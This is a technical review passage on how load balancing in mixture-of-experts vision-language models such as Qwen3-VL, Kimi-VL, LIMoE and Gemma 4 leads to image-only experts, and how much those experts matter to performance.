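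How much skipping experts hurts performance depends heavily on which tokens skip them. Making every token in Qwen3-VL use one expert instead of eight saves about as much computation as Huang and colleagues' method, but it kept only 60% of performance. They found that their method skips far more experts for image tokens than for text tokens. With 18 image tokens per text token, as in the prompts used for Qwen3-VL's routing map, image positions account for 95% of all expert selections, so a model could skip 88% of selections without skipping any at text positions. The high skipping rate is therefore consistent with the finding that silencing experts at image positions reduces performance only slightly.

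Huang and colleagues also found that FFN layers in Kimi-VL change the direction of image vectors less than that of text vectors, which may be one reason image tokens need fewer experts. Charts were again a weak point for Qwen3-VL, whose ChartQA score fell by 7.3% in relative terms, compared with an average of 2.7%, although its captioning score fell by about as much as its ChartQA score.

In *FastMMoE*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2025) halved the number of experts for every image token in InternVL3.5 from the third layer on. They found that even this crude rule had a negligible effect on average performance.

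### Dense models and CogVLM

Image tokens may need little FFN computation in dense models too. *ViCA* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5 stayed close to its original performance after being retrained to skip every FFN for image tokens. Load balancing can't explain this result, because LLaVA-1.5 has no experts. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), however, reports that removing the FFN for image tokens did more harm than removing attention among them, although performance on general reasoning tasks changed little in either case.

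Nobody seems to have run comparable removals on CogVLM or similar models. Wang and colleagues trained a separate model for each ablation, so the rest of the model could adapt to the missing part. None of those models kept the visual expert's attention weights while leaving out its FFN, so the ablations don't show how much that FFN contributes.

The missing test would be simple because the visual expert's FFN processes only image tokens, so removing it would directly affect only those tokens. Researchers could zero the FFN's output in a trained CogVLM, then try the gentler change of replacing it with its average. If CogVLM behaved like Qwen3-VL, it would lose little ability except at reading text in images, and it would not need the FFN's 4.33 billion parameters to answer most questions about images. A large drop in performance would be harder to interpret, because CogVLM was trained with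 the FFN always present and its later layers may rely on the usual size and direction of the FFN's output.

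## How load balancing produces image-only experts

Qwen3-VL performs almost as well without its 727 vision-exclusive experts, yet they receive a quarter of its expert selections for image tokens. Ge and colleagues attribute this to load balancing. Training has to keep all the experts in use, and there are enough image tokens to fill the experts that text leaves unused. Much of the evidence fits this explanation, although balancing probably widens an existing separation between image and text tokens more than it creates one.

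### Two balancing methods

Without load balancing, rarely used experts would receive too few tokens to learn much. *Switch Transformers* (2021) describes a common remedy, an extra term in the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = \alpha N \sum_{e=1}^{N} f_e P_e.$$

Here $N$ is the number of experts in the layer, $f_e$ is the share of the batch's selections that go to expert $e$, and $P_e$ is the router's average probability for that expert. When $f_e$ and $P_e$ are equal for every expert, the term is smallest if all experts are used equally, where it equals $\alpha$. The share $f_e$ has no gradient, so it acts as a weight on $P_e$. The larger $f_e$ is, the more the loss falls when the router lowers $P_e$. The coefficient $\alpha$, which is 0.01 in *Switch Transformers*, sets the weight of balancing relative to next-token prediction. Qwen3-VL's developers used a loss of this kind.

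Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, avoid that competition by leaving the training loss alone. They choose the $k$ experts with the highest $s_{i,e} + b_e$, where $s_{i,e}$ is the router's score and $b_e$ is a bias for each expert. After each batch they update the bias:

$$b_e \leftarrow b_e + u\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar{c} - c_e),$$

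where $c_e$ is the number of tokens the expert has just received, $\bar{c}$ is the average over all experts, and $u$ is a small step such as 0.001. An underused expert's bias rises until more tokens choose it. The weights on the chosen experts' outputs still come from the original scores. In a language model with a billion parameters, the busiest expert in a layer received on average 4% more than an even share of tokens, compared with 72% under a balancing loss.

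Kimi-VL and the text model DeepSeek-V3 both use this method. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the method and an additional loss that DeepSeek-V3 uses to discourage extreme imbalance within a single sequence. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, every expert's final load is within $N-1$ tokens of the target. A bias can therefore force an even load, whereas a weak balancing loss only encourages one. Neither method distinguishes image tokens from text tokens.

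### Why image tokens fill the idle experts

Suppose a layer has ten experts, each token uses one, and a batch contains 900 image tokens and 100 text tokens. The text tokens already go to experts 1 to 4, 25 to each, while the image tokens go to experts 3, 4 and 5. The last column gives the balancing loss divided by $\alpha$, assuming $P_e = f_e$.

| Arrangement | Experts 1–2, each | Experts 3–4, each | Expert 5 | Experts 6–10, each | Loss / $\alpha$ |
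|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25 text | 25 text, 300 image | 300 image | None | 3.03 |
| Only text moves, best case | 14 text | 300 image | 300 image | 14 text | 2.71 |
| Only images move | 25 text, 75 image | 25 text, 75 image | 100 image | 100 image | 1.00 |
| Both spread evenly | 10 text, 90 image | 10 text, 90 image | 10 text, 90 image | 10 text, 90 image | 1.00 |

Moving only image tokens brings the balancing loss to its minimum, while moving only text tokens barely lowers it because there are too few of them to fill the idle experts. Spreading both types evenly gives the same minimum loss but moves text tokens away from the experts they rely on, which could make text prediction worse. Once the image tokens have evened out the load, the balancing loss does not push text tokens to other experts. By then, the number of experts that only image tokens use has grown from one to six,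 and all six meet Ge and colleagues' definition of vision-exclusive.

Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Relax Within, Balance Across*, prove the general point. Let $a$ be the fraction of tokens that are image tokens. If the image loads differ from even use by a small $\Delta_e$ at each expert, the total load is still perfectly even when the text loads differ by

$$-\frac{a}{1-a}\,\Delta_e.$$

With $a = 0.9$, an expert's share of the text tokens can deviate from an even share nine times as much as its share of the image tokens does. Expert 6 in the example receives no text, but makes up for it by receiving 11.1% of the image tokens, only 1.1 points above an even share.

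The example assumes that the router already sends text mostly to certain experts. This is true of many vision-language models because they start from a trained language model. Without that initial preference, the mixed arrangement in the last row would satisfy load balancing equally well.

### An early case: LIMoE

The problem appeared in an extreme form in LIMoE, a Google model that learns to match images with captions and doesn't generate text. *Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE* (Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues, 2022) reports that most experiments used 3 to 17 image tokens per text token. Each expert could process only a fixed number of tokens and dropped the rest. Under the usual balancing losses, the image tokens spread evenly across experts, while the text tokens could all go to one expert that had no room for them. In one standard setup, the router could bring a balancing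 loss to within 0.5% of its minimum while dropping every text token.

Mustafa and colleagues added two losses based on entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many experts and low when it is concentrated on a few. For the $n$ text tokens in a batch, with routing probabilities $r_i$ and average $\bar{r}$, these are

$$\Omega_{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} H(r_i), \qquad \Omega_{\text{global}} = \max\big(0,\; \log S - H(\bar{r})\big).$$

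The local loss makes the router concentrate each token's probability on a few experts. The global loss makes text tokens together use at least about $S$ experts. Images also had a global loss, but it was almost always inactive because image tokens already used nearly all the experts.

In the largest LIMoE, image tokens outnumbered text tokens by about 27 to 1, and only three or four of the 32 experts in a layer processed text. The total load could have been nearly even with all the text on a single expert, since text made up 3.6% of the tokens and an even share for one expert is 3.1%. But Mustafa and colleagues had set $S$ to 4 in this model. When they varied $S$ in a smaller one, the number of text experts followed it closely, while performance hardly changed once $S$ was high enough. The balancing rule therefore largely determined the number of text experts.

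The imbalance between image and text tokens was only part of the problem. With equal numbers of both, the entropy losses still raised accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, from 26.8% to 40.7%.

### Switching off Kimi-VL's bias

Kimi-VL still applies its load-balancing bias after training, so Ge and colleagues could set it to zero without retraining the model. The number of vision-exclusive experts fell from 144 to 53, and 40 of those had also been vision-exclusive with the bias on. The eight experts that image tokens used most in each layer received 54% of image selections, up from 27%. No benchmark score changed by more than 5 points, or six questions out of 120, which is within the noise of the test.

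This is direct evidence that the bias shapes the routing map, but part of the drop may come from how "vision-exclusive" is defined. A vision-exclusive expert must receive more than an even share of image tokens, and fewer experts can do so when image tokens are concentrated on a few of them. An expert that still receives little text would stop counting as vision-exclusive if its share of image tokens fell below that threshold. Counting all experts that meet the ten-to-one ratio, regardless of load, would show how much of the drop is due to changes in text routing.

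The router and experts also learned their weights with the bias in place. Setting it to zero afterwards doesn't show what they would have learned without it, so the 53 remaining experts could still result from balancing during training.

Ge and colleagues conclude that models with more balanced routing have more vision-exclusive experts, but this depends on the measure of balance. Qwen3-VL has a higher effective number of experts for image tokens than Kimi-VL, and a larger share of its experts are vision-exclusive (11.8% compared with 8.7%). But as a fraction of the experts available, the effective number is higher in Kimi-VL (86% compared with 75%), so by that measure Kimi-VL has the more balanced routing.

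### Training Qwen3-VL on text alone

If image-only experts are spare capacity, the model might start using them for text once training no longer includes images. Ge and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-VL on written dialogues for 1,200 steps of about 16,000 tokens each. They updated the routers and added a small LoRA adapter to every expert. They then trained each version on image captions for 400 steps to see whether any lost visual ability returned.

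The seven conditions differed only in how they handled routing to the experts. Three used the balancing loss with $\alpha$ at 0, 0.01 or 0.1. Two more kept $\alpha$ at 0.01, but one froze the adapters of the vision-exclusive experts and the other blocked routing to those experts during training. The last two replaced the loss with a bias, updated in steps of 0.001 or 0.02. Ge and colleagues tested vision with 40 questions from each of POPE, MMVP, V* and TextVQA, and the table shows the total number of correct answers out of 160.

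| Condition | Text selections on vision-exclusive experts | Text loss, nats per token | Correct after text training | Correct after captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 3.1% | 0.874 | 133 | 134 |
| Loss, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 3.6% | 0.874 | 136 | 135 |
| Loss, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 4.5% | 0.876 | 133 | 134 |
| Loss, adapters frozen | 3.6% | 0.874 | 134 | 136 |
| Loss, experts blocked | 2.9% | 0.876 | 135 | 130 |
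| Bias, step 0.001 | 11.3% | 0.936 | 132 | 135 |
| Bias, step 0.02 | 9.9% | 0.934 | 130 | 130 |
| Captions only, no text training | – | – | – | 133 |

Initially, 2.7% of expert selections for text tokens went to these experts, compared with 11.8% under an even split. Only the bias brought the share close to 11.8%. Under the balancing loss, the share shifted just as much with the adapters frozen, so the change came from routing and did not require the experts to adapt to text. Using the extra experts did not improve text loss, which was about 0.06 nats higher while the bias was active.

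Vision performance did not clearly drop in any condition, but a loss of a few percentage points could go undetected. Each question is worth 2.5 points on a benchmark, and a total of 133 out of 160 has a standard error of nearly 5 answers.

With the bias active, the vision-exclusive experts' share of image selections also rose, from 27% to 59%. Images then used these experts about five times as heavily as text did, below the ten-to-one ratio that had defined them as vision-exclusive. The bias can therefore reduce exclusivity, although it seems to increase it in Kimi-VL. The effect depends on which tokens' load the bias is balancing.

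Without load balancing, the vision-exclusive experts remained separate from text for all 1,200 steps, so the separation does not need continuous balancing to persist. But this was a short adaptation of an already trained model, on at most 20 million tokens, so it can't show how the separation first arose.

### Balancing images and text separately

Two groups have changed the balancing rule to treat text and image tokens differently. In *Long-tailed Distribution-aware Router For Mixture-of-Experts in Large Vision-Language Models*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2025) keep the balancing loss for text tokens and drop it for image tokens. They argue that most image patches show background, and that forcing an even load scatters the few with important detail over many experts, so that no expert receives enough of them to specialise.

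Cai and colleagues' method raised the average scores of two versions of MoE-LLaVA, a small model with four experts in each MoE layer, from 57.6 to 58.8 and from 61.1 to 62.3. Part of the gain may come from extra computation, because the method also sends image tokens for which the router has unusually strong preferences to all four experts instead of two. However, they also report that dropping the balancing of image tokens improved another model, GMoE, on image benchmarks.

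Wu, Jin and colleagues keep balancing for both types but compute it separately:

$$\mathcal{L} = a\,N\sum_e F^I_e P^I_e + (1-a)\,N\sum_e F^T_e P^T_e,$$

where $F$ and $P$ are the loads and average probabilities for image tokens ($I$) or text tokens ($T$), and each image counts equally however many patches it has. An excess of images can no longer make up for a shortage of text. In the ten-expert example, only the fully mixed arrangement would minimise this loss.

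One experiment compared the ordinary balancing loss with separate losses for image and text tokens. It used a dense 4B Qwen3-VL whose FFNs had been split into four experts, two of which process each token. Both versions started from the same weights and trained on the same data. The gap between image and text routing was the sum of the absolute differences in load over the experts, so 0 means identical routing and 2 means no overlap. It was 0.80 with the ordinary loss and 0.14 with separate losses. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 65.8% and 66.1%, respectively, and in three other models it also differed by at most 0.3 points. This is the clearest evidence that the choice of balancing rule can change how far image and text routing separate without much effect on performance.

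Wu, Jin and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.95 between image and text loads under the ordinary loss. This adds less evidence than it seems to, because if the total load is perfectly even across experts, image and text loads must deviate from their averages in exactly opposite directions.

Their results also suggest that ordinary balancing preserved these preferences more than it created them. When they raised the balancing coefficient from 0.001 to 0.1, the unevenness of image routing (the standard deviation of the loads divided by their mean) fell from 0.60 to 0.45, and that of text routing fell from 0.65 to 0.45. But images made up only about 54% of the training tokens, so neither type was numerous enough to fill the idle experts easily on its own. Repeating the comparison with nine image tokens for every text token would be a better test of Ge and colleagues' explanation.

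### Would any router separate images from text?

A simpler explanation is that image and text vectors lie so far apart that almost any router would send them to different experts. Wu, Jin and colleagues plotted the vectors entering the routers of a model trained without a balancing loss, and image and text tokens still fell into different regions, so the separation doesn't depend on balancing. The plots don't show how far apart the regions are, though, because they were made with t-SNE, which preserves neighbourhoods better than distances.

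Differences between the vectors can explain why the router initially favors different experts for image and text tokens. They don't explain why image tokens spread over so many experts, since Kimi-VL concentrates them on fewer when its bias is removed. They also don't make separate routing inevitable, because the model trained with separate losses routed both types almost alike, although that training could also have changed the vectors. Both explanations can hold if the vectors determine which experts the router favors for each type and balancing determines how far the image tokens spread.

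The balancing account fits released models less well. If image tokens exactly filled the gaps left by text, the cosine similarity between the image and text deviations from even use of the experts would be −1. On 64 requests, Wu, Jin and colleagues found a median across layers of −0.08 in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and +0.11 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

One possible reason is that developers balance load over a much larger and more varied set of tokens than these requests contain. *EMO* (2026) explains that balancing over a few documents at a time pushes each document's tokens towards many experts, while balancing over a large batch allows different documents to use different experts. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) says that the text model Qwen3-235B-A22B relies on balancing over the whole batch. If Qwen3-VL's training did the same, text-only documents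 in the batch would count too, and the relevant ratio of image to text tokens would be that of the training data, not the 18 to 1 in Ge and colleagues' prompts.

### Gemma 4 and other gaps in the explanation

Load balancing can explain why one expert can replace another at image positions. If training spreads similar image tokens over many experts, those experts may learn similar functions. But load balancing does not explain why Qwen3-VL still answers most questions when no routed expert processes its image tokens, or why questions that require reading text in images are the exception.

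Gemma 4 is the hardest case because it does depend on its experts at image positions. *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026) classes its routing as concentrated because the router strongly favours a few experts for each token. Kimi-VL without its bias routes images about as narrowly but hardly depends on those experts, so Ge and colleagues doubt that concentration explains why Gemma 4 depends on its own.

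Kimi-VL without its bias is an imperfect comparison for Gemma 4. It still spreads image tokens over an effective 48% of the experts in a layer, compared with 27% in Gemma 4. More importantly, Kimi-VL's experts were trained while the bias was spreading image tokens among them, and concentrating those tokens afterwards can't give the experts specialised functions they never learned. Gemma 4's experts may have received concentrated image tokens throughout training, but none of these studies establishes how Google balanced them. A fairer control would be a Kimi-VL trained from the start without balancing its image tokens. If silencing its experts at image positions then harmed performance as much as it does in Gemma 4, the difference between the existing models would lie in how their experts were trained.
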